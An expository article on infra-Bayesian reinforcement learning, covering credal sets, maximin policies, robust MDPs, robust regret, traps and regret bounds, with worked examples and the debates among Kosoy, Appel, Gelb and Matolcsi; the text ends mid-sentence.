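# Infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning

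## The problem of learning when the truth is not among the hypotheses

Infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning is a mathematical theory of agents that learn by trial and error in a world too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts online as Diffractor, have developed it since 2020 as part of a research program in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. An ordinary Bayesian learner treats each hypothesis as a complete description of the world, assigns it a probability, and picks the actions that do best on average. An infra-Bayesian learner can use hypotheses that describe the world only partially. Each hypothesis may be compatible with many probability distributions, and the learner judges a course of action by how well it does under the worst of them. Kosoy and Appel made this change because the strongest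 guarantees in standard learning theory hold only when the truth is among the learner's initial hypotheses.

### A bird with two levers

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that act, observe what happens and adjust. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (Brittany Gelb, 2025) explains the basic terms with a bird that steps on one of two levers to get seeds. This kind of problem is called a two-armed bandit.

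At each step, the bird (the agent) presses lever A or lever B (its action), and then either seeds fall or nothing happens (its observation). The reward is 1 if seeds fall and 0 otherwise. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each next action for every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation for every history and action. In a bandit, these probabilities depend only on the lever pressed, but in general they can depend on the whole history. The policy and environment together determine the probability of each history, and therefore the expected reward.

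Suppose pressing A gives a reward 80% of the time and pressing B 50%. A bird that knew this would press A every time and earn 80 rewards on average in 100 presses. A bird that picks at random would earn 65. Regret is the reward a bird would have earned had it known the right hypothesis, minus the reward it earned, so the second bird's regret is 15 on average.

The real bird doesn't know how often each lever releases seeds. It has a hypothesis class, the set of descriptions of the environment that it can consider. Suppose the class contains two hypotheses. Lever A releases seeds 80% of the time in the first and 20% in the second, while lever B releases them 50% of the time in both. A prior gives each hypothesis a probability before the bird has seen anything, say one half. If the bird presses A once and seeds fall, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.8.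 The Bayes-optimal policy gets the most seeds on average over the prior, and it must balance pressing a lever for information against pressing the one that currently looks best.

A hypothesis class is learnable if some family of policies brings average regret to zero on every hypothesis in the class as the horizon, the length of time that counts, grows. The bird's class is learnable because the bird can settle the question with a modest number of presses on A, and the reward lost on them, averaged over its life, goes to zero as that life gets longer. For a class that isn't learnable, Gelb borrows an example from the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, in which a first step to the left leads to heaven forever and a first step to the right leads to hell forever, and pairs it with the opposite environment. Whatever probability the agent gives to stepping left, its average regret is at least one half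 in one of the two. Irreversible mistakes like this, called traps, are a serious problem for any theory of learning, but Kosoy and Appel designed infra-Bayesianism to address a different problem.

### When no hypothesis is true

The bird's success depended on one of its two hypotheses being correct. The assumption that the true environment is in the hypothesis class is called realizability. When it holds, and the prior gives the truth any positive probability, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins guarantees that the agent's predictions about the policy it follows converge to the right ones. The agent can still be wrong about what would have happened under another policy. The theorem does not apply without realizability.

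Sometimes little harm follows. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes an agent that watches coin flips and assumes that the coin has some fixed bias, with every bias equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, it gives the next head a probability of

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2},$$

which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the flips in fact alternate strictly between heads and tails, the estimate settles at 1/2. That misses the pattern, but no fixed bias does better.

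Now suppose the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of every run of heads, the rule gives heads a probability of exactly 2/3, but the next flips are all tails. However much data the agent has seen, it favors the wrong side for about the first third of each new run, and the runs keep getting longer.

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Appel and Kosoy, 2020) argues from limits on computation that an agent in the physical world should expect the truth to be missing from its hypotheses. The agent has to work out what its hypotheses predict, so each one must take less computation than the agent itself. The world takes more, since it contains the agent and may contain other agents that are larger still. Kosoy told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational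 complexity". Because every one of their hypotheses describes such a world, they assign this belief probability one, and no observation can change it.

An agent also cannot have a perfect model of itself. If someone showed it a prediction of its next action, it could do the opposite. Gelb calls this limit irreflexivity, and it extends to any environment that contains a good predictor. If Omega, a hypothetical predictor, has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob cannot have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would include a perfect model of Bob. Two equally matched agents cannot perfectly model each other either, because Alice would have to simulate Bob simulating Alice, and so on without end. Learning theorists call this the grain of truth problem. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) discusses one attempted solution, by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, which gives agents "reflective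 oracles". It works only if all the agents use the same oracle, so someone must coordinate their designs in advance.

A reader of Gelb's post doubted that complexity was the real obstacle. Suppose a function assigns a number to each network, and there are two hypotheses about what it returns. One is the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, and the other is the size of the largest group with no connections at all. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute either on large networks. Yet one query can tell them apart, because on a network with every possible connection the first answer is the number of points and the second is 1. So a learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis that it could never simulate. The reply under the post accepted the example but called such cases contrived. A realistic agent would need a class of hypotheses that people can write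 down without knowing everything about the universe, that is feasible to learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe. That seems far too much to hope for, and the reader's example doesn't make it more likely.

Other branches of learning theory have long studied failures of realizability. In classification, for example, there are good results showing that a learner approaches the best approximation in its hypothesis class. Kosoy points out that reinforcement learning has far fewer such results. The best approximation may also be of little use when something in the environment reacts to the agent's choices.

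### Dutch-booking Bayesians

Gelb illustrates this with a betting game. There are two yes-or-no questions whose answers are independent, each with a one-half chance of being yes. In every round, Omega chooses one of the questions to ask Bob, who may bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10, an incorrect one loses $1, and refusing costs nothing. Omega knows the answers and is good at predicting how Bob will bet.

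Bob is a Bayesian. He has a single joint probability distribution over the two answers and over which question Omega will ask. He also makes an ordinary assumption about causes, that his bet does not change the true answer. Once he hears the question, his distribution gives either yes or no a probability of at least one half. Betting on that side is worth at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1.10-\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1=0.05$$

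dollars to him, so he bets. This is true of any joint distribution he might hold, including one on which Omega's choice of question is correlated with the answers. He can suspect Omega of anything he likes, and some bet will still look favorable.

Omega, meanwhile, has predicted what Bob would say to each question. Both of those answers are right with probability 1/4. In the other three quarters of cases at least one is wrong, and Omega asks that one. Bob's true expected payoff per round is

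$$\tfrac{1}{4}\times 1.10-\tfrac{3}{4}\times 1=-0.475,$$

a loss of about 48 cents on a bet that he expected to gain from. A series of bets that each look acceptable and together produce a sure loss is a Dutch book. (Here Bob wins one round in four, so the loss becomes practically certain only over many rounds.) He can escape by giving up his causal assumption and supposing that his bets somehow alter the facts, which is a strange thing for him to have to believe.

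Omega's choice depends on Bob's whole plan for answering, and none of Bob's hypotheses allows for this. Gelb's infra-Bayesian character, Ingrid, holds a set containing all the distributions that Bob might have chosen from, and values each option by its lowest expected payoff across the set. For any pair of answers she might plan to give, the set includes a distribution under which Omega asks the question she would get wrong. Every bet therefore has a negative value for her, and she refuses to bet because refusing has a value of zero. If Omega really picked questions at random, she would be giving up five cents a round by refusing.

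### What Kosoy wants the theory for

Infra-Bayesianism is one part of the learning-theoretic agenda, a project that aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Kosoy first described the agenda in 2018 and restated it in April 2023. In the restatement, she complained that people often treat infra-Bayesianism and the agenda as the same thing.

The agenda starts from AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI has a prior over all computable environments, gives more weight to those that a shorter program can describe, and chooses actions to maximize expected reward. Kosoy objects that no computer can run AIXI, and that being optimal on average over its prior gives no assurance about the one universe the agent is actually in. She adds that realizability fails even for AIXI, since a world containing a second AIXI is not computable and so is missing from the first one's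 prior. She wants infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning to supply the missing assurance through a proof that the agent will do well, in some precise sense, in each environment of a broad kind, even though it has no exact description of any of them. One of the alternatives she lists is to accept a regret that grows with the distance between the truth and the nearest hypothesis.

Kosoy compares the agenda's approach to AI safety with cryptography. A security proof doesn't protect someone who uses a birthday as a password, but it shows that a system is secure if a few stated assumptions hold. She wants alignment proofs to work the same way. She also argues that experiments alone are a poor guide to how a system will behave at a larger scale or in a new domain. In her view, a theory helps even when nobody calculates with it, just as understanding heat and entropy helps an engine designer reason.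 A later, undated funding proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, has the same aims. In it, Kosoy describes CORAL, the research group she forms with Appel, and its plan to prove that alignment methods work "under clear, well-defined assumptions". The proposal presents infra-Bayesianism mainly as a way around the grain of truth problem in situations with several agents.

David Matolcsi, a mathematician who had spent three months studying the theory under Kosoy's mentorship, doubted in February 2023 that any of this would help in time. He first presented the case for the agenda, using chess as an analogy. It is very hard to predict how the program AlphaZero or the champion Garry Kasparov will play by examining AlphaZero's network or Kasparov's neurons. But both play roughly like minimax, the exhaustive procedure that always chooses the move whose worst outcome is best. Minimax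 is far too slow to run but simple enough to prove things about. It never loses to scholar's mate, a four-move trap for beginners, so it is reasonable to expect that Kasparov and AlphaZero won't either. Powerful AI systems might likewise approximate an ideal agent, in which case we could learn about them by proving theorems about the ideal.

Matolcsi accepted the principle but thought the first dangerous AI systems would not be close enough to the ideal for it to be useful. He imagined them as about as capable as Napoleon and the bomb designer Edward Teller combined, with an immense ability to copy themselves. Napoleon pursued goals fairly consistently and sometimes changed his mind when the evidence changed, so in a weak sense he approximated a Bayesian agent, or perhaps an infra-Bayesian one. Matolcsi thought the difference between the two would not have helped British generals predict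 Napoleon's movements, or helped his schoolteacher raise him to be a peaceful citizen. He expected the first transformative AI to be a similar jumble of heuristics, but more alien.

Kosoy's side answers that developers might deliberately build powerful AI on principles they understand, or that theorists might find that deep learning already approximates the ideal in some exact sense. In a 2023 statement, she called it plausible that today's deep learning algorithms are already learning with the kind of prior she is looking for. Matolcsi was skeptical of both answers.

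The chess analogy seems weaker than it first looks. The rules of chess define the ideal player exactly, and anyone can see from the games how well the programs play. For agents in the open world, there is no agreed ideal and no way to measure how far a given system is from one, which is what Matolcsi was asking about. His objection is stronger against applying the theorems to systems that people built without the theory than against using the theory to design new ones, though much then depends on whether anyone builds those first. The objection also doesn't weaken Kosoy's point about experiments, since test results on a jumble of heuristics are at least as hard to extrapolate.

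### From 2020 to 2026

The theory grew out of scattered posts by Kosoy on "incomplete models". Appel set out to summarize them but found that the details did not work. After five months of joint effort, the two published the first posts of the infra-Bayesianism sequence in August 2020. By their own account, Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel filled in the proofs and wrote everything up. They no longer recommend the sequence to beginners because its notation is obsolete.

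For some years, the theory had many definitions but few results about how well infra-Bayesian agents learn. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), a technical companion to his critique, Matolcsi called the general guarantees "pretty weak", though he found it plausible that the theory was getting closer to the problem. Kosoy's master's thesis, which she presented in the post *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits* (May 2024), gave regret bounds for a family of bandit problems. A journal version, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, followed in July 2025. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, April 2025) extended the analysis to a much wider class of decision problems. Gelb's introductory series, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, also began in spring 2025.

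*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026) presented the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on small bandit problems.

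## Hypotheses as sets of probability distributions

All infra-Bayesian hypotheses use sets of probability distributions, as Ingrid's did in the betting game. An agent that uses them must evaluate its options without a single probability for each outcome and learn which of its hypotheses hold.

### An urn with at most 25 red balls

Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and an observer knows only that at most 25 are red. A Bayesian might give each number from 0 to 25 the same probability, which makes the chance of drawing red 12.5%. The observer could instead have Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty to which an agent assigns no probabilities. (The economist Frank Knight wrote about "unmeasurable uncertainty" in 1921.) This is different from assigning a probability with little confidence. The observer's belief is the whole set

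$$\Theta=\{P : 0\le P(\text{red})\le 0.25\}.$$

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so it always has a worst member, not just a sequence of worse and worse ones. "Convex" means that it includes every mixture of its members. If an urn of 100 balls might have 10 red balls or might have 20, somebody might also have flipped a coin to choose between those two urns, which would make the chance of drawing red 15%. An observer with no view about which urn is likelier can't rule that out. Including mixtures doesn't change the worst-case expected payoff, because the expected payoff under a mixture is an average of the payoffs under its parts and so is never lower than the lowest of them.

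The observer values a payoff $f$ by its lowest expectation over the set:

$$\mathbb{E}_\Theta[f]=\min_{P\in\Theta}\mathbb{E}_P[f].$$

By this rule, a ticket that pays \$1 if the ball is black is worth 75 cents, and a ticket that pays \$1 if it is red is worth nothing. Someone who holds both tickets is certain to get \$1, but the separate values add up to only 75 cents, so no single probability distribution could produce them.

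Credal sets predate infra-Bayesianism, which appeared in 2020. Aryal and colleagues trace them to work by Isaac Levi in 1980 and Peter Walley in 1991, in a field called imprecise probability. Kosoy has said that infra-Bayesianism's contribution is to combine these ideas with reinforcement learning theory, which studies what agents can learn when they make many decisions in sequence.

### Laws and maximin policies

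One credal set is enough for a bystander. An agent's actions affect what it will see, so it needs a credal set for each policy it might follow. A law is an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, which maps each policy to a credal set over histories. (Gelb and Kosoy call it a "crisp causal law".) The usual way to get one is to start with a set $\mathcal{E}$ of environments. A policy $\pi$ and an environment $\mu$ together determine a distribution $\mu^\pi$ over histories, and the law collects these distributions and fills in the mixtures and the boundary:

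$$\Lambda(\pi)=\overline{\mathrm{ch}}\,\{\mu^\pi:\mu\in\mathcal{E}\},$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{ch}}$ stands for the closed convex hull, the smallest closed, convex set that contains them all.

A law is true of an environment if, for every policy, the distribution the environment produces is in the law's credal set for that policy. Several laws can be true at once, whereas at most one complete description of the world can be. For example, "at most 25 red balls" and "at most 40 red balls" are both true of an urn with 20 red balls.

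If $R$ is the total reward, the worst-case value of a policy under a law is

$$V_\Lambda(\pi)=\min_{\nu\in\Lambda(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_\nu[R],$$

and the maximin policy is the one that makes $V_\Lambda(\pi)$ as high as possible. Writers on the subject like to imagine an adversary called Murphy, who knows the agent's whole policy and picks the worst distribution that the law allows. Murphy can be patient. He may treat the agent well for a while if that teaches it a lesson he can exploit later.

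Infra-Bayesianism uses the worst case, rather than the best case or something in between, because the worst case produces guarantees. Kosoy gave this reason to a reader of the original sequence who suspected that other rules would give much the same results. If a law is true, its maximin policy earns at least the law's maximin value, whatever else is happening in the world. A policy chosen for its best case has no such guaranteed minimum.

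### Sumatran tigers

A Markov decision process (MDP) is an environment in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. In a robust MDP, each pair of state and action has a credal set of distributions over the next state instead of a single distribution. Gelb calls this a supra-MDP and illustrates it in *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* with a conservation group that looks after a local population of Sumatran tigers.

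Each year the group either pays for protection against poachers or does nothing. The tigers could go extinct in any year, and extinction is permanent. If the group pays for protection, they survive the year with probability 0.94. If it does nothing, their survival depends on how well connected the subpopulations are, which is hard to measure and shifts with things like the supply of prey. The survival probability is 0.80 when connectivity is 25% and 0.92 when it is 50%. The group believes connectivity is between these two values, so its credal set for doing nothing contains every survival probability from 0.80 to 0.92.

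Suppose a year's survival is worth 1 and managing reduces the payoff by 0.1. Managing is then worth $0.94-0.1=0.84$. Doing nothing has a worst-case value of 0.80, so the maximin agent manages. An agent that assumed the midpoint of the range would value doing nothing at 0.86 and choose that instead.

The maximin agent's choice isn't obviously the wiser one. Managing gains 0.04 over doing nothing if connectivity is bad, but loses 0.08 if it is good. Minimax regret, a rule that minimizes the largest possible shortfall, would therefore favor the midpoint agent's choice. Kosoy responds that minimax regret reduces to maximin if the hypotheses may depend on the agent's reward function, so the theory can express that preference too. For a group that wants a guaranteed minimum, though, 0.84 is the highest available.

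With several years ahead, the group can work backward from the last. Let $V_n(s)$ be the maximin value of state $s$ with $n$ decisions left, $T(s,a)$ the credal set for action $a$, and $r(s,a,s')$ the reward for a step that ends in $s'$. Then $V_0(s)=0$ and

$$V_n(s)=\max_a\min_{\theta\in T(s,a)}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\theta}\big[r(s,a,s')+V_{n-1}(s')\big].$$

(Gelb's printed formula, which counts losses, omits the loss from the current step.) With one year left, living tigers are worth 0.84. With two years left, managing is worth $0.94\times(1+0.84)-0.1\approx1.63$, while doing nothing is worth $0.80\times1.84\approx1.47$ in the worst case. The midpoint agent now also manages, because it estimates that managing is worth 1.65 and doing nothing 1.60. Survival this year matters more when another year follows, so the two agents disagree only about the last year.

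The calculation is fast whenever a computer can quickly find the worst member of each credal set. For the tigers, it only has to check the two ends of the range. The true probabilities can change in any way from year to year, even in response to everything that has happened so far, and the robust MDP is still true as long as they stay inside the credal set.

### Merging states

The tiger model leaves almost everything out. A full model might include 30 yes-or-no facts about the forest and so have over a billion states. Gelb's post shows how to turn a huge MDP like this into a small robust MDP that is true of it.

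Choose a map $c$ that sends each detailed state to a coarse one. Here every state with living tigers goes to "extant" and every other state to "extinct". For a coarse state $\tilde s$ and an action $a$, take the next-state distributions of all the detailed states that $c$ merged into $\tilde s$, form their closed convex hull, and relabel the outcomes as coarse states:

$$\tilde T(\tilde s,a)=c_*\Big(\overline{\mathrm{ch}}\,\{T(s,a):c(s)=\tilde s\}\Big).$$

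The operation $c_*$ relabels the states by adding up the probabilities of detailed states that merge. If, in each of the billion states, the chance of surviving a year is 0.94 with management and between 0.80 and 0.92 without it, the result is exactly the two-state tiger model, regardless of how or why connectivity changes over time.

The small model allows everything the real forest can do at each step. So if a policy is sure to earn some amount in the small model, it will earn at least that much in the forest, provided that the rewards depend only on the coarse states and actions. However, the guarantee is lower than it would be with a more detailed model. A group that could measure connectivity would do nothing in a good final year and get 0.92, while a group using the coarse model would settle for 0.84. Merging more states widens the credal sets and weakens the guarantee further.

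This is how the theory deals with the failure of realizability. The agent only needs a hypothesis class of small laws, at least one of which is true of the world and informative enough to be useful. It doesn't have to know the billion-state model or do the merging. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of its own movements and the objects it handles, but people's behavior calls for a set of distributions, partly because people react to what the robot did earlier.

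According to Appel and Kosoy, most earlier research on robust MDPs was meant for agents trained in a simulator. The developer draws a ball of distributions around each of the simulator's predictions to protect the agent against small errors in them. This requires an accurate simulator. Appel and Kosoy want an agent that learns directly from the real world, without knowing in advance which robust MDP is true. This still requires some assumption about the hypothesis class, because the law under which anything may happen is true of every environment and guarantees nothing.

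### Robust regret

To say that an agent has learned a law, one needs a standard to hold it to. Robust regret is regret measured against the maximin value of a true law:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\Lambda)=\max_{\pi'}V_\Lambda(\pi')-V_\Lambda(\pi).$$

A learnable class is defined as in the example of the bird's two levers, but with laws in place of environments and robust regret in place of ordinary regret. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) uses the same standard for bandits. An adversary secretly picks a hypothesis from a class the learner knows, and the learner's total regret must grow more slowly than the number of rounds, whichever hypothesis the adversary picked.

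Suppose the conservation group gets a new reserve every year, so that extinction in one doesn't affect the next. It considers two laws. Under the wide law, the survival probability without management is between 0.80 and 0.92, and under the narrow law it is between 0.90 and 0.92. Their maximin values are 0.84 and 0.90. If the narrow law is true, so is the wide one. A group that always managed would have no regret under the wide law but a regret of 0.06 every year under the narrow one. To have low regret under both, it must sometimes try doing nothing, and stop managing if the tigers survive often enough. Appel and Kosoy point out that, in general, an agent with low regret under every law in its class earns, on average, at least about the highest maximin value of any true law in the class.

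Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows that a simple policy achieves this in bandit problems. The agent usually takes the action with the best average payoff so far, and tries the others less and less often but never stops trying them. If the narrow law is true, the long-run average from doing nothing can't fall below 0.90, however Murphy varies the odds. So the agent is either doing nothing or doing something that has paid at least as well. If Murphy makes a bad action pay well for a while and then lowers its payoff, the action's average drops and the agent switches.

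Matolcsi also reports a broader theorem by Kosoy about laws with finitely many states, some of which may be hidden from the agent. A class of such laws is learnable if the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does. The original tiger problem fails this condition because no action brings the tigers back.

Research on adversarial problems more often measures regret against the best action in hindsight. This standard is stricter than the maximin value, and too strict for robust MDPs. Appel and Kosoy cite a theorem that in some robust MDPs, this regret grows exponentially with the horizon. Measuring regret against the maximin value avoids the problem.

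### Why there is a prior over laws

Robust regret is defined for one law at a time. To pick a single best policy for a whole class, Kosoy and Appel give each law a weight $\zeta(\Lambda)$, with the weights adding up to one, and choose the policy that maximizes

$$\sum_\Lambda \zeta(\Lambda)\,V_\Lambda(\pi).$$

This is the same as minimizing the weighted average of the regrets, because the maximin values don't depend on the agent's policy. If the class is countable and learnable, and every law has positive weight, the resulting policies learn the class. Because the class is learnable, some family of policies brings the average regret to zero. The policies that minimize this average must do so too, which requires their regret on every law to go to zero.

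Readers of Gelb's series found it odd that this arrangement has ordinary probabilities over laws, Knightian uncertainty within each law, and ordinary probabilities again within each environment. They asked what justifies assigning probabilities to laws if the agent can't assign them to environments because the truth isn't among its hypotheses. One reader thought it more natural to have a credal set of laws and minimize the largest regret.

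Kosoy replied that the theory allows this. An agent can also have Knightian uncertainty over laws, and both the average and the largest regret are then special cases. Her papers with Appel bound the largest regret and use no prior. But she also defended the prior, arguing that even when the exact truth is missing from the class, the class probably contains some informative law that is true. One could start with an ideal prior over exact hypotheses, which would take too much computation to use, and replace each hypothesis with a simple law that is true of it, keeping the weights. One can also view the prior as a decision about which regrets matter most. Complicated laws take longer to learn, so no single bound can cover all of them unless one limits their complexity. A prior gives them less weight instead, and the regret on any one law is at most the average regret divided by that law's weight.

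The second reading, in which the weights state how much regret the designer will tolerate on each law, seems safer. The wide and narrow tiger laws can both be true, so their weights can't be the probabilities of competing possibilities, as the bird's were. They make sense as probabilities only if one remembers the exact hypotheses that the laws replaced. The second reading doesn't depend on those hypotheses.

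### The charge of pessimism

Newcomers to the theory often object that worst-case reasoning is paranoid. One reader pointed out that in the worst case he would have a stroke in the next few seconds, and that he doesn't choose plans by how well they would work if that happened.

Kosoy answered that an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't either. One of its laws can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and the agent will learn that law and plan accordingly. In her words, infra-Bayesianism "assumes the worst only of that which is not only unknown but unknowable". For example, an agent with only the wide tiger law would keep paying for protection forever, while an agent that also has the narrow one finds out that it can stop.

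A law that predicts doom whatever the agent does also has no effect on its choices. Suppose an agent gives 95% of its weight to an ordinary bandit problem and 5% to a law under which a meteor may strike and make every action worthless. Each action is then worth 0.95 times its value in the bandit problem, so the ranking doesn't change. Another reader replied that some actions, such as tearful goodbyes, keep their value when a meteor is coming. With only 5% of the weight on the meteor, the agent would make such gestures only if it gave up very little by doing so, as with a phone call to its parents. The reader would be right if the agent had Knightian uncertainty about whether the meteor was coming, instead of assigning weights.

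Matolcsi found a less obvious problem, which arises when things go better than the agent's laws predict. He imagines an agent that has learned that hot stoves burn and expects everything else to go as badly as possible. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. At first, it takes the good luck for a trick to make it touch the stove. But if enough good things happen, they outweigh the harm of a burn, and Murphy would not have allowed them just to get the agent burned. No law in the agent's class then accounts for what it sees, and a policy with low regret may do anything, including touch the stove.

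His more careful version uses square-free numbers, which no square larger than 1 divides (1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10 and so on). The agent observes a 1 at every square-free step and a 0 at the rest. Suppose it loses ten points for each 1 and one point each time it takes a foolish action, and that its policy is to take this action only for as long as the observations follow the pattern. About 61% of steps are square-free, so the policy loses about 7.1 points per step. If the agent's only law is that anything may happen, it expects to lose ten points per step, because Murphy could show it nothing but 1s. The policy loses less than that, so it has no regret.

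The class can also include a law under which every fourth and every ninth observation must be a 0. This law allows 1s at two thirds of steps, so a sensible policy never loses more than about 6.7 points per step. The foolish policy can lose 7.1, a regret of about 0.4 per step, so a learning agent must avoid that policy. The law only approximates the pattern, but closely enough to rule out the mistake. Matolcsi considers this the main hope of infra-Bayesian learning and a real improvement on the classical theory. He doesn't know how detailed a class of laws would have to be to protect an agent in all the environments it is likely to meet.

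One remedy is a law that limits the average loss from events unrelated to the stove, but it is hard to choose the period to average over. If the period is fixed, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually violate the law. If the period is the agent's whole lifetime, the law changes with the horizon, and the definition of learnability no longer works. For example, the agent could then have a law under which stoves start turning things to gold only after they have burned the agent for half its life, and it could test that law only by spending half its life touching stoves.

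The pessimism objection seems mostly wrong about what these agents would do, at least when they have a good class of laws. The stove problem is harder to dismiss. Even the agent that touches the stove gets at least the reward that its best true law guarantees, but that guarantee is too weak to stop the agent from giving up extra reward when the environment is better than the law's worst case.

### Traps

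Some classes of hypotheses remain unlearnable in infra-Bayesian theory, as in classical learning theory. Each of the two environments in Hutter's heaven-or-hell example is also a law whose credal sets each contain just one distribution, so the classical argument still applies. No policy has low regret in both environments, so the class made up of the two is not learnable.

Putting both environments into a single law doesn't help. If heaven is worth 1 and hell 0, an agent that steps left with probability $p$ has a worst-case value of $\min(p,1-p)$, which is highest at $p=1/2$. An agent that flips a fair coin Murphy can't predict would then have zero robust regret, but only because regret is now measured against a best worst-case value of one half, and the agent would still end up in hell half the time.

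Matolcsi notes that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of what an agent should do about traps, although the real world has many, death being the most obvious. The learnability theorems exclude traps by assuming that the agent can always recover.

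## Regret bounds and the cost of computing them

A learnable class only guarantees that average regret reaches zero eventually. A regret bound limits how much reward the agent can lose along the way. If total regret grows like $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, a hundred times as many rounds makes the average regret ten times smaller. Researchers have proved bounds of this kind for bandits and for robust MDPs. The proofs avoid traps by assuming the agent starts afresh in every round or episode. But nobody has found an efficient way to run most of the algorithms.

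### A combination lock

*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves the theorem that Appel and Kosoy cite against measuring regret by the best policy in hindsight. In its setting, a learner plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps against an opponent. Both players see the current state and act at the same time. The learner then sees its reward and the next state, but never the opponent's action. One can view a robust MDP as such a game, with Murphy as the opponent.

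Their hardest case works like a combination lock. The opponent fixes a secret string of $H$ bits, and the learner gets the high reward only if it acts correctly at every step of an episode. The right action depends on the secret bit and on the current state. Because the opponent randomizes the states, they reveal nothing about the bits, and the only clue is the reward at the end. The learner might as well face a bandit with $2^H$ levers. Its regret against a policy that knows the combination is at least of order

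$$\min\big(\sqrt{2^H K},\,K\big).$$

With 20 steps there are about a million combinations, so the learner needs on the order of a million episodes before its average regret can start to fall. More computing power doesn't help, because the learner lacks information.

The maximin value is much easier to reach. An opponent who chose the combination after seeing the learner's policy could limit the learner's chance of opening the lock to one in a million. The maximin value therefore includes almost none of the prize, so a learner that never opens the lock has almost no robust regret.

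Whether the learner can avoid needing exponentially many episodes depends on the hypothesis class. Suppose the class had a separate law for each combination, under which the opponent could randomize the states but not change the secret string. The true law would then guarantee the prize, and the learner would again need exponentially many episodes. Low regret can be harder to achieve when a class contains more laws of this kind.

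### Imprecise bandits

In her 2024 thesis, Kosoy studied bandits in which each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set of outcome distributions. In every round, the agent picks an arm and Murphy picks a distribution from that arm's set, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. Existing algorithms for adversarial bandits can handle a small number of arms. Kosoy was interested in very large or infinite sets of arms, where the agent must use what it learns from one arm to judge the others.

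One of her examples is a doctor who chooses the doses of several drugs each month for a patient with three possible symptoms, A, B and C. Medical studies have produced a formula for the probability of A under each treatment, with one unknown number that varies from patient to patient, and formulas for the probability of C given each combination of A and B, with four more unknown numbers. Nobody can predict B, which may depend on the patient's whole history. A hypothesis is a choice of values for the five numbers. Its credal set for a treatment contains every distribution that agrees with the formulas, whatever probability the distribution assigns to B.

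Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (imprecise upper confidence bound), keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far. It finds the one with the highest maximin value and plays that hypothesis's best arm repeatedly. If the arm's average reward is at least this value, the agent has no regret, because the true hypothesis is still in the set and its maximin value is no higher. If the average reward is lower, the average outcome eventually contradicts the hypothesis. Once the average is precise enough to rule out a large part of the set, the algorithm discards the hypotheses that don't fit and starts again with the best one left.

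Kosoy assumes that linear equations on the expected outcome define each credal set. Apart from a term that grows only logarithmically, the regret after $T$ rounds is then at most

$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{R}{\sigma}\,D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}\,\sqrt T\Big),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms, $D_Z$ is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and $D_W$ is the number of independent equations. The number of arms doesn't appear.

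The other two parameters, $\sigma$ and $R$, are geometric. The credal set is the part of the flat surface defined by the equations that lies inside the set of all possible outcome distributions, and $\sigma$ is the sine of the angle at which the surface meets the boundary of that larger set. If the angle is shallow, an average outcome can almost satisfy the equations and still be far from the credal set, so an arm's average reward can be much lower than a hypothesis guarantees without providing much evidence against the hypothesis. $R$ resembles a condition number and measures how unevenly changes in the hypothesis affect the equations. For the doctor, $\sigma$ is 1 and $R$ is at most 12, so neither increases the regret bound much.

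Kosoy also proved that some dependence on both parameters is unavoidable. In one family of problems, the arms are points on a sphere in $D$ dimensions. As the angle shrinks to zero, the credal sets become half-spaces, defined by an inequality instead of an equation, and regret grows at least like $T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$. With 21 dimensions that is $T^{0.9}$, close to the linear regret of an agent that doesn't learn. When a positive gap separates the hypotheses in a suitable sense, IUCB's regret grows only logarithmically. Kosoy did not analyze how much computation the algorithm needs.

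### The decision-estimation coefficient

In 2025, Appel and Kosoy treated a far wider class of problems. Their framework includes episodic reinforcement learning, because an "action" can be an entire policy for one episode and the observation can be everything that happens in that episode. $\Lambda(a)$ denotes the credal set that a law $\Lambda$ assigns to action $a$, and $V^*_\Lambda$ denotes the law's maximin value.

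They adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for ordinary hypotheses. Given its current prediction about the environment, an agent would like each action either to earn nearly as much as it could under any hypothesis or to produce evidence against the hypotheses under which it could earn more. The coefficient measures how much regret must remain under hypotheses that the agent's actions cannot distinguish from its prediction.

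This requires a distance between predictions and hypotheses. For single distributions, Appel and Kosoy use the Hellinger distance,

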